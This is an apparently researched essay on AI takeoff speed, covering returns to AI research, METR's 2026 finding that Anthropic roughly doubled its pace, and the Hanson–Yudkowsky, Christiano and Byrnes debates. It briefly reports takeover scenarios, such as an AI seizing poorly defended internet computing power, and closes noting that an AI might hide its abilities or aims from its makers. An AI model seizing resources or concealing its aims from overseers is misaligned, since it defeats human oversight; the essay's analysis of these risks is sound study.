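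They had doubts about the equation too. Economists developed it for whole economies, in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply that effort by a thousand or more within a few years. Under the equation, a large enough workforce could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The equation also treats smarter researchers as equivalent to more researchers, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given increase in intelligence is worth.

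Compute made a large difference to their result. They considered the case exactly between substitutes and complements (ρ = 0), where adding researchers without adding chips has diminishing returns but no cap. They guessed that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute. A 1 per cent increase in labour then raises research effort by only a third of a per cent, which cuts the effective r to a third of its original value and puts all their central estimates below 1. The estimate for image recognition, for example, would fall from 1.4 to about 0.47, so each doubling would take more than twice as long as the last.

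Ho and Whitfill proposed experiments instead of more statistics on old data:

- Give researchers different compute budgets at random and compare how much progress they make.
- Take algorithms that work in small training runs and test whether they still work in large ones.
- Vary the algorithms and the training data separately, to find out how much of "software progress" is really better data.

The second experiment would address the disagreement with Davidson most directly, but a proper test needs enough chips to train a leading model. Few organisations have them, and most of those are the companies whose plans are in question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives. A company could run the experiment with AI agents in place of people, or ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

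They also derived a test that works before AI has taken over all the research. It multiplies three quantities:

1. how much algorithmic efficiency rises with research effort, which they put at 1, as above;
2. how much research effort rises with the capability of the models;
3. how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency.

If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without any more people or chips. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and put the third quantity at about 6.5. For the product to reach 1, the second must be at least 1/6.5, so a one-point gain on the index must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimated that the actual gain per point since coding agents arrived was 9 per cent. That puts the product at about 0.6, too low for self-sustaining acceleration,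 though they thought it was rising. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so the 15 per cent threshold is more useful than the conclusion that the product is below 1.

Even a product above 1 might later fall below 1. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each using half the compute, and AI gets better and better at improving one of them. Once that process uses almost no compute, training still needs half as much compute as before, so efficiency has only doubled. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as in making models cheaper to run, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

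The equation with r also combines two kinds of progress that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates. Efficiency gains produce more AI research per chip, while capability gains reduce the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so a company that gains only in efficiency gets more and more done on the tasks it has already automated but still has to wait for people to do the rest. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it can't be used to determine whether a limited supply of chips would stop an explosion that no longer needed human labour.

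### From hours to months

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a takeoff "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". In 2014 Bostrom defined fast takeoffs as lasting minutes to days. In *AI 2027*, going from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes about nine months, though the underlying forecast allows for many years. Davidson and Houlden also considered a timescale longer than days or weeks, asking how many years of progress might fit into one.

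The longer figures come mostly from a slower first doubling and from waiting time, rather than from lower estimates of the return on research. Forethought's range for r goes up to 2, which is easily enough for an explosion. A seed AI would have edited its code and run the new version immediately, so nobody had a reason to assume an initial doubling time of months. The modern calculation starts from real software, for which Eth and Davidson guessed a doubling time of a month or two even after full automation. Training runs and experiments also set a minimum time for each round of improvement, which the source-code version didn't have.

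If the first doubling after full automation takes one month, all the later doublings fit within another four months at r = 1.5, and within two and a half at r = 2. Eth and Davidson wrote that if an explosion occurred, software might soon be doubling every few days or faster. An explosion over several months would still be a hard takeoff by the broader definition, and it lies within their range of estimates, but only if compute doesn't slow it down.

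Some people still defend a view closer to the old picture. Soares's threshold, like the one between chimpanzees and humans, doesn't depend on r, so the evidence on returns to research has little bearing on it. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that a new kind of AI could go from unimpressive to superintelligent with very little research in between. It would learn more as a brain does and need far less compute than today's language models. If he is right, the estimates of r and σ don't apply to the new technology, because they all come from the existing one. His argument depends on an invention that nobody has made, so the longer figures are the better guide for a takeoff that begins with the methods companies were using in 2026.

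## Speed in practice: what had been measured by late 2026

The seed AI writers had nothing to measure, because no program was improving itself in any sustained way. By late 2026, AI companies had used their own models for research long enough that outsiders could study whether progress had sped up. In the most thorough study, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the extra speed probably came from AI. This is the best evidence so far of a feedback loop in AI research, but it doesn't show how strong the loop is.

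### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and test scores, and interviewed its researchers. They used only these sources and did not try out the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

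The main evidence METR could publish is the trend in Anthropic models' scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated unreleased models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. After October 2025, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two.

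METR combined this trend with the evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Some disagreed, and the team wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR explained that a clear acceleration would normally be surprising because discoveries get harder to find and progress depends on growing computing power, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast.

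### How firm the doubling is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index has no natural unit, so the distance between two models depends partly on how much harder one test is assumed to be than another. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about the spread of task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR also varied the statistical method, the benchmarks and the models it included, but that almost every version gave an estimate of around two.

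The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection, which Rodriguez considers the best she has seen. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Some of Anthropic's figures fit this reading. The company put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an earlier trend of about 13.6 points a year, or about five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the same trend.

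The newer internal models count against Ord's reading. If there had been a single jump, later models should improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit this pattern but argues that the internal ones do not. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the newer models. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris said that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. He may well be right, but outsiders can't check the reasons that Anthropic removed.

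The size of the speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger. The speed-up also looks smaller against other developers' models than against Anthropic's own past. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals had. If it was catching up, part of the extra speed should disappear once it draws level. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

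All these figures describe tasks whose answers are easy to grade. AI may have improved less at open-ended work, in which case the index overstates the acceleration. The index could also understate the acceleration. METR pointed out that AI's scores on mathematics tests had not started rising much faster, even as AI made progress on famous unsolved problems.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

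A company can speed up its research without AI by hiring more people or buying more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. This figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. If it is right and the pace has doubled, then by the simplest calculation Anthropic's pace without AI would be only about 1.2 times what it was.

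The interviews suggest that AI helps by letting researchers try more ideas. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another told METR that promising directions had emerged because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Testing more ideas partly makes up for the models' weak research taste, since a team that can test ten ideas has less need to guess which one is best. But each test uses chips, so this approach works only while there are enough of them.

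Employees reported much larger gains for themselves. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express notes that this was double the figure they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave the polls very little weight because staff answered with emoji and little thought. Even an accurate answer would describe only one person's work, and a researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster still has to wait for it to run.

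The models mostly assisted people rather than replacing them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's view that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. It had therefore measured recursive self-improvement in the loose sense, with people still involved.

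### The companies' own measures

Anthropic and OpenAI both published measures of automation in September, Anthropic in a post on measuring the pace of AI development and OpenAI in *Research acceleration*. Anthropic had also reported in June how much more code its engineers were shipping. None of the three directly measures the pace of progress.

| Measure | What counts | Result | Who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
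| Research that Claude "leads" | Claude does the work from end to end while people supervise | Under 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026, 26 per cent in August | Anthropic, using its own models |
| "Automated research intern" | A system does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | OpenAI said on 6 September that it had reached this goal | OpenAI |
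| Code shipped | Average output per engineer per quarter, compared with 2021–2025 | 8 times as much | Anthropic |

Anthropic's 26 per cent is a share of the work, which is a poor guide to speed. Suppose that Claude took over 26 per cent of what people used to do, without taking any of their time, and nothing else changed. The same people could then do the remaining 74 per cent about 1.35 times as fast. This is well short of a doubling, so if METR is right, much of the gain must come from Claude's help with work that people still lead. The share also gives all research equal weight, although Claude might be leading the less important projects, or ones that nobody would otherwise have done.

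OpenAI's term "intern" is a fair description of the system. Help Net Security reports that humans still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A system that needs that much attention can be useful, but a company running a million copies would need a great many supervisors.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the code figure to make a rough estimate of productivity. He assumed that each line of Anthropic's new code was as good and as concise as before. Under that assumption, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could achieve. The assumption is generous, since AI models can easily produce long-winded code, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the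 value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR gave reasons to doubt the size of these gains too.

Even if researchers' productivity truly doubled, AI progress would not necessarily double. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic makes this distinction in its safety policy. The policy defines doubled progress as achieving in one year what would have taken two at the earlier pace.

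McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks". Four days later, the company wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it still planned to publish more soon. On 10 November it told investors in a filing that it had met its policy's threshold for doubled progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which models, how much acceleration or when. In an essay at the end of the month, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future.

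### Reasons to think the loop is weak

The most direct test of whether AI can do research alone was small. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned out similarly.

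Two cases can't establish a success rate, and the original authors may be unusually strict judges of work on their own subject. The result still fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where models were very useful for implementing ideas but did not yet make the most important contributions alone. Research can speed up a good deal under these conditions, as long as people have time to supply the judgement.

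In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026), a science fiction author and technology forecaster, estimates that even if AI did all the research, the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that progress takes exponentially more resources as ideas get harder to find, so companies may need better AI just to keep up their existing pace. He also thinks that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. He says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he asks for better data.

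Cunningham and colleagues judged in September that the feedback was "not currently strong enough", because the product in their test was about 0.6 and needs to exceed 1.

All three works came out before METR's report, and none of their authors appears to have responded to it publicly by the end of November. METR's finding most weakens Naam's essay, which claims that there are no signs of acceleration. There are now signs of it at Anthropic, although an acceleration at one company doesn't show that the whole industry has sped up.

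### Why a doubled pace fits several futures

METR's doubling doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research. Suppose growth in staff and chips alone would bring one unit of progress a year. If the product is 0.5, that unit makes research productive enough to add another half, which adds a quarter, and so on, so the total approaches 2. If the product stays at a constant p below 1, the pace eventually settles at 1/(1 − p) times the pace without feedback, and the same sum applies to Yudkowsky's chain reaction.

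| Product | Pace once it settles |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Never settles |

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the product at 0.6, which would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast, within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times. Naam's estimate that the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger implies a product of only 0.1 to 0.2, if Naam's measure of strength is comparable. That would speed up progress by at most 25%, less than the 30% at the bottom of METR's range.

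A lasting doubling of this kind would depend on the company adding staff and chips at the old rate. If it stopped adding them, progress would gradually slow, because each gain would lead to a smaller one. Anthropic was still expanding, so its doubled pace can't show whether progress would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, as a software intelligence explosion requires.

The table also shows why the doubling should give sceptics little reassurance. Raising the product from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the pace from 2 to 5, and raising it further to 0.9 doubles the pace to 10. Better models could raise the product by taking over more of the research. The pace also lags behind a rising product, so by October 2026 the product could already have been higher than a doubled pace implies.

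A shortage of chips could hold the pace near its present level. Suppose the polls are right and Anthropic has the equivalent of 12 times as much research labour. Under the earlier formula for combining researchers and experiments, if ρ is −1, research goes about 1.8 times as fast, and more labour could raise that to at most 2. If ρ is −0.2, research goes about 3 times as fast, and the limit is 32. Both speeds are within METR's range, so METR's measurement doesn't show whether Anthropic is close to its limit or far below it.

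METR looked for such limits and found no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments over the next 12 months. This finding favours the more explosive reading, but METR wasn't confident in it, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

The most useful new evidence would be the pace over the following year. Suppose Anthropic makes two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in the first year. If the cause was a single jump, the next year would bring only one year's worth. If the gain is lasting, it would bring two years' worth again, and if an explosion is beginning, it might bring four. By October 2026, only the first of these years had passed.

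There were faint signs that the pace was still rising. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and that the estimates of 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 from METR came later. Each figure estimates the trend over a long period rather than the speed at one date, but newer models would raise such an estimate if the pace were increasing. METR also saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen again, and listed this among the reasons it might be underestimating the acceleration.

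Several forecasters changed their minds after reading the report. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong and called the report a big update towards expecting superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris now gave about a one in three chance that AI companies would build superintelligence within a year. Greenblatt's error is a good reason to expect more from AI assistance than he had. But superintelligence within a year or two would also require the loop to keep getting stronger, which METR considered a substantial risk but had not observed.

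### Compared with AI 2027

Mowshowitz puts METR's finding several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. But METR measured improvement in the models from all causes, while the story's pace multiplier covers only algorithms, which account for about half of normal progress. Doubling the overall pace therefore takes a multiplier of 3, which OpenBrain reaches in January 2027 with Agent-2. If Anthropic had doubled its pace by October 2026, it was about three months early. Ord's figure of 1.4 is equivalent to a multiplier of 1.8, between the 1.5 of Agent-1 in early 2026 and the 3 of Agent-2, so on his figure Anthropic would be roughly on schedule.

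The speeds are more alike than the abilities behind them. Agent-2 almost matches the best research engineers and has some research taste, while much of Anthropic's gain seems to have come from people trying more ideas with AI help. The AI Futures Project had since lowered its expectations of how much AI would help before coding is fully automated, but METR's result suggests that the original story may have been closer to right on that question.

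The pace then rises much faster in the story. OpenBrain's multiplier goes from 3 in January to 10 in June, which raises the overall pace from 2 to about 5.5 times normal in five months. If Anthropic followed the same curve from October 2026, it would reach that pace around March 2027. METR could not rule out much faster progress within six months, but a pace still near 2 by then would put Anthropic behind the story.

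## The size of the project: a small team or data centres

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought he could build a seed AI on a cluster of ordinary computers, whereas OpenBrain and Anthropic both depend on enormous data centres. This assumption has changed more than any other in the original scenario. A few people still argue that ordinary computers would be enough, but only for a type of AI that nobody has invented yet.

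Hanson later described the small project in his book *Age of Em* (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016). One AI and a small supporting team start with resources that are "tiny on a global scale". They find a big innovation in the architecture of AI software, which quickly leads them to several related ones. The AI then becomes better at theft or innovation than the rest of the world put together. This requires a few discoveries to be worth more than everything else the world's researchers know, and the team to be able to use them without much hardware.

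### Why a few people seemed enough

Yudkowsky based his faith in a few insights largely on an argument about evolution. In a 2008 essay reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he pointed out that natural selection began by accident and has hardly improved its own methods since. A smart programmer would come up with its few improvements, such as sexual reproduction, in the first ten minutes of thinking about the problem. Yet this process produced the human brain. Evolution needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

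He also thought that people give the scientific method credit that belongs to the brain. Telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment wouldn't enable them to do science. If most of the difference between a chimpanzee and a physicist comes from the design of the brain, a team that understood the design wouldn't have to build centuries of knowledge into its AI, because the AI could learn or rediscover it.

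Ordinary chips already ran millions of times faster than neurons. Yudkowsky also thought that human brains were "comically inefficient", as Steven Byrnes (2025) puts it in *Foom & Doom 1*, so a better-designed mind might need less computing power than a brain. It also wouldn't have to stay on its first computers. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky mentioned an AI that takes over all the poorly defended computing power on the internet and then defends it against other AIs.

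The speed of one neuron is a poor guide to how many chips would match a brain, because the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections working in parallel. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Jacob Cannell makes the related objection that training an AI as general as a person takes a massive amount of computing, on the scale of what a brain uses. He argues that an AI couldn't avoid this by making modest changes to its source code.

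### The scale in 2026

The leading companies chose the expensive approach. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. In September, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. A gaming graphics card draws a few hundred watts, so Colossus 2 uses more power than a million of them.

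In February, Dean Ball wrote that OpenAI planned to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months.

These figures show what current methods need, or at least what companies are willing to pay for them. They don't prove that intelligence always needs this much, since a human brain uses far less power than a data centre. Whether a few people could find a method that needs less depends on where capability comes from, which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about from the beginning.

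### UberTool

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with a thought experiment about a firm. Some tools help to improve other tools, and sometimes a whole set of tools improve one another. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement. Most of these storms soon end, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson asked his readers to imagine being a venture capitalist approached by a company called UberTool. The company has identified a set of tools that can improve one another, and it wants money to spend millions on making them do so. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements for its own tool developers. It plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries, which amounts to taking over the world. With so much to gain, even a tiny chance of success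 might justify the investment. Hanson asked what it would take to convince the investor that UberTool had even that chance.

Hanson's test case was Engelbart, whose laboratory had tried something similar. In 1962, he foresaw in detail what the tools would look like, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. It is hard to think of a better head start on such an important technology. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving them.

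Hanson doubted that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled through time and seen a demonstration of modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights to work well, and these usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says he expects intelligence to improve through lots of little things too, as organisms and industries do, although people like to reduce academic fields to simple essences. Even human language and culture seem to him to have come from several modest changes to the brain. He would like more research on whether any single large innovation has ever made a big difference to a system's performance.

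The two also argued about history. Yudkowsky held that progress speeds up most when a change improves whatever is doing the improving, as sex did for evolution and science did for people. A program that can rewrite all of itself would be the extreme case. Hanson checked this theory against the three great accelerations in human history: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The theory seemed to predict that the first was by far the largest, but the three look similar in size. It also seemed to imply that writing led to farming and scientific thinking led to industry. Hanson found this implausible, since few early farmers could write, and what people wrote didn't help much with farming. He thought that farming came from a slow accumulation of knowledge about plants and animals, and guessed that industry came from networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy.

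Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't even thought of farming as a major innovation, and that Hanson was reading too much into a few remarks. In Yudkowsky's account, farming mattered because it fed more people, who could then do more thinking, and because its surplus eventually supported cities, where people invented writing. This is reasonable, but it leaves his theory without most of its historical support. It also doesn't refute Hanson's more general point that a program may have complete freedom to change itself and still lack the wisdom to make useful changes.

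### How ideas spread between firms

A team with a great idea still has to keep its rivals from copying it. Hanson listed more than a dozen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while the first farmers and the first industrialists gained much less over everyone else. He thought this was mainly because information leaks far more easily between people than between early organisms. The table applies six of his factors to AI companies in 2026.

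| Factor | Effect on the leader's margin | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of information | Smaller, because rivals copy | Much is secret, but some companies, such as DeepSeek, publish methods |
| Shared standards | Smaller, because rivals can use what they learn | Leading language models share the Transformer design |
| Dependence on other firms | Smaller, because suppliers gain too | Most need outside chips, and all need customers or investors |
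| Unequal resources | Larger | Few companies can pay for the largest training runs |
| Cumulative advantage | Larger, because past wins help with the next | Models speed up work on their successors |
| Lumpy design | Larger, because a few choices decide quality | Disputed |

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors but added others. The most important was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea, and he saw no reason why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools. Yudkowsky also expected less sharing than in Engelbart's day, because scientists who want similar things will share an invention like the mouse, but AI projects with different values have less reason to cooperate.

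A leading AI company resembles UberTool in that it uses its models to build better models, does most of this work in private, and keeps many of its methods secret. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* says that outsiders don't understand well how algorithms have improved since GPT-3, because the details are largely proprietary.

AI companies differ from UberTool in how they fund their work. UberTool could operate on a few million dollars and some minor patents, while an AI company has to sell its best work, or at least a recent version of it, to pay for the next data centre. Its customers, including its rivals, can study what they buy. Yudkowsky said he would be suspicious of an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because its owners wouldn't be acting as if they believed in their own plan. By that standard Anthropic fits the UberTool model poorly, since it announced its doubled progress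 in a filing for investors.

Hanson's argument about small insights is also less comforting than it was in 2008. He was right that capability takes an enormous amount of accumulated material. Language models get much of their capability from text that millions of people wrote, which no small team could have produced. But Hanson thought the small insights had to come from a large community, and a company with hundreds of thousands of automated researchers might have such a community inside its own data centres. His objection is therefore much stronger against a few people in a basement than against a very large UberTool.

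### Weaker versions first

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers, so some of his case now looks dated. Christiano took over the argument for a gradual takeoff and debated it with Yudkowsky in late 2021. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, summarises the exchange.

Christiano argued that if somebody can build an impressive machine this year, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful one last year. So weaker AI should change the economy well before any AI is powerful enough to take over. World output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano predicted that it would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He gave about a one in three chance to a fast takeoff instead.

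Useful early versions of an AI attract investors, whose money pays for more researchers and bigger computers. That leaves fewer easy discoveries for a small team. Yudkowsky brought up AlphaGo, which was far better than earlier Go programs. Christiano answered that there hadn't been enough interest in AI for people to build the programs in between. He expected far fewer such jumps once companies were investing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars.

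Yudkowsky thought that weaker versions might have little economic effect, partly because governments can take years to approve something like a self-driving car. He also argued that some inventions have no useful weaker version. The Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly at all, rather than enlarging somebody else's. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of its ideas and 10 per cent of its transactions. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to spaceships.

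Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so it could leave an easy improvement unused for a very long time. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it does set one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies are always looking for useful abilities, so they should leave fewer easy improvements unused.

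Events since then have mostly favoured Christiano. Models that can't yet do AI research alone already have many paying customers, and investment has reached the level that he and Yudkowsky were discussing. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* counts this investment as evidence favouring a gradual takeoff by a factor of about two. Evidence of that strength would raise confidence in a gradual takeoff from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent, but would lower confidence in a sudden one only from 95 per cent to about 90 per cent.

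A sudden takeoff wouldn't necessarily favour a small team either, because steady progress can have abrupt effects. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. If the progress comes from more chips and more researchers, the company with the most of both will probably reach 200 first. A small team can win only with an idea that the large companies lack and that doesn't need their hardware.

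### Byrnes and the brain-like alternative

Byrnes thinks such an idea exists. He believes language models lack what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and companies are making up for this with huge amounts of compute and research. He doesn't expect language models to ever become superintelligent.

Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain also has to be simple enough to fit in the rather small human genome. People used that one design to invent farming, science, computers and rockets. Byrnes expects that a brain-like AI could also learn new subjects without being redesigned, and that it would work out how to operate a new kind of robot, for example.

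His estimates bring back much of the small project:

- **Hardware.** One gaming graphics card could train and run an AI that thinks as well and as fast as a person. In practice, he expects researchers to use at least ten or so data-centre chips.
- **Training.** It would take a thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4, and perhaps a couple of weeks.
- **Research.** Going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*.
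- **Time.** The same step would take two years at most, and possibly almost no time at all.

A commenter estimated that 3 × 10²³ calculations, roughly what a brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 on rented chips. At that rate, a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or 2 × 10²² calculations, would cost about $13,000. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train such an AI once they knew how.

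The 30 person-years start when the new type of AI first does something impressive that language models can't. They don't include inventing it, which Byrnes guesses will take another 5 to 25 years. He thinks most of the difficulty comes before that first impressive result, because a brain-like AI can't get a quick start by imitating human text. It has to build up to human understanding on its own, much as AlphaZero, DeepMind's later game-playing program, learned Go without human examples. After that, he expects it to pass the human level with little extra research.

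Byrnes's scenario, like Yudkowsky's, involves a small team and a sudden takeoff, but it doesn't require recursive self-improvement. He argues that by the time an AI was good enough at AI research to rewrite itself, it would already be good at nearly everything else.

### The replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt answered with a version of Christiano's argument. Researchers will probably build an inefficient brain-like AI before an efficient one, and the inefficient one will need a lot of hardware. He expects someone with a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. People could also combine early versions of the new method with language models, which would make the change more gradual.

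Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core is quick to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of the core of modern language models, but developing them took many years of research. The example of Go also supports Byrnes less than it seems to. Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times as much compute to get from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. A small team might not be able to pay for that, but a company with a large data centre easily could.

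Byrnes rejects mixing the two methods. In his example, Alice asks Bob what he means when he says something she doesn't understand, whereas a language model in training becomes more likely to say the same thing in the same situation. Byrnes thinks copying Bob this way would make Alice worse at learning, so he expects that mixing in imitation would hinder a brain-like AI. But Greenblatt's argument requires only that some combination be useful, and Byrnes's example, which covers one kind of imitation, doesn't rule that out.

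Another participant argued from evolution. Natural selection keeps a change only if it is useful at the time, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that each helped a little. Researchers who discover these parts one by one should then see gradual progress. A third commenter gave the best answer. Engineers developed the steam engine in small steps, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain's parts in the wrong order could likewise see sudden progress, even though the brain evolved gradually.

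The claim about a single graphics card looks weakest. A reply to Byrnes's post on LessWrong treats each of the brain's 100 trillion connections as one number in a neural network. Storing them at one byte each would take 100 trillion bytes, thousands of times what a gaming card holds. The comparison is very rough, and a good algorithm might not need a number for every connection. But Byrnes doesn't defend his figure in the post. He bases it on his opinions about which calculations the brain performs, and neuroscientists still disagree about how the cortex works.

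One commenter puts the chance of the full basement scenario at about 3 per cent. Here, a small team with fewer than 32 leading data-centre chips takes an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. Byrnes allows up to two years, so his scenario should be somewhat more likely. The commenter also gives about a 10 per cent chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of progress comes before AI can fully automate AI research. Such an advance could just as well happen at a large company.

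Large companies may even be the most likely to make the discovery. Byrnes expects language models to help with it only as ordinary research tools do, but METR's interviews suggest that the models already let Anthropic's researchers test many more ideas. A company that found an AI able to run on the hardware in a basement would have no reason to limit itself to that much hardware. Byrnes expects that by then the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of a human-level AI, and the largest AI companies could start with far more copies than any small team.

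## Secrecy, warning signs and the chance to stop

People can stop a takeoff only if they know it has started. A project might hide its work from the rest of the world, and an AI might hide its abilities or aims from its own makers. These problems need different remedies, because an inspector, a journalist or an unhappy employee can expose a secretive company but can't reveal something the company hasn't noticed. People worried about both problems in the 2000s and still do. The worry about a deceptive AI has changed little, but the secretive project people have in mind is now a famous company with models that outsiders have never seen, rather than an unknown team.

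### Obscure projects and patient machines

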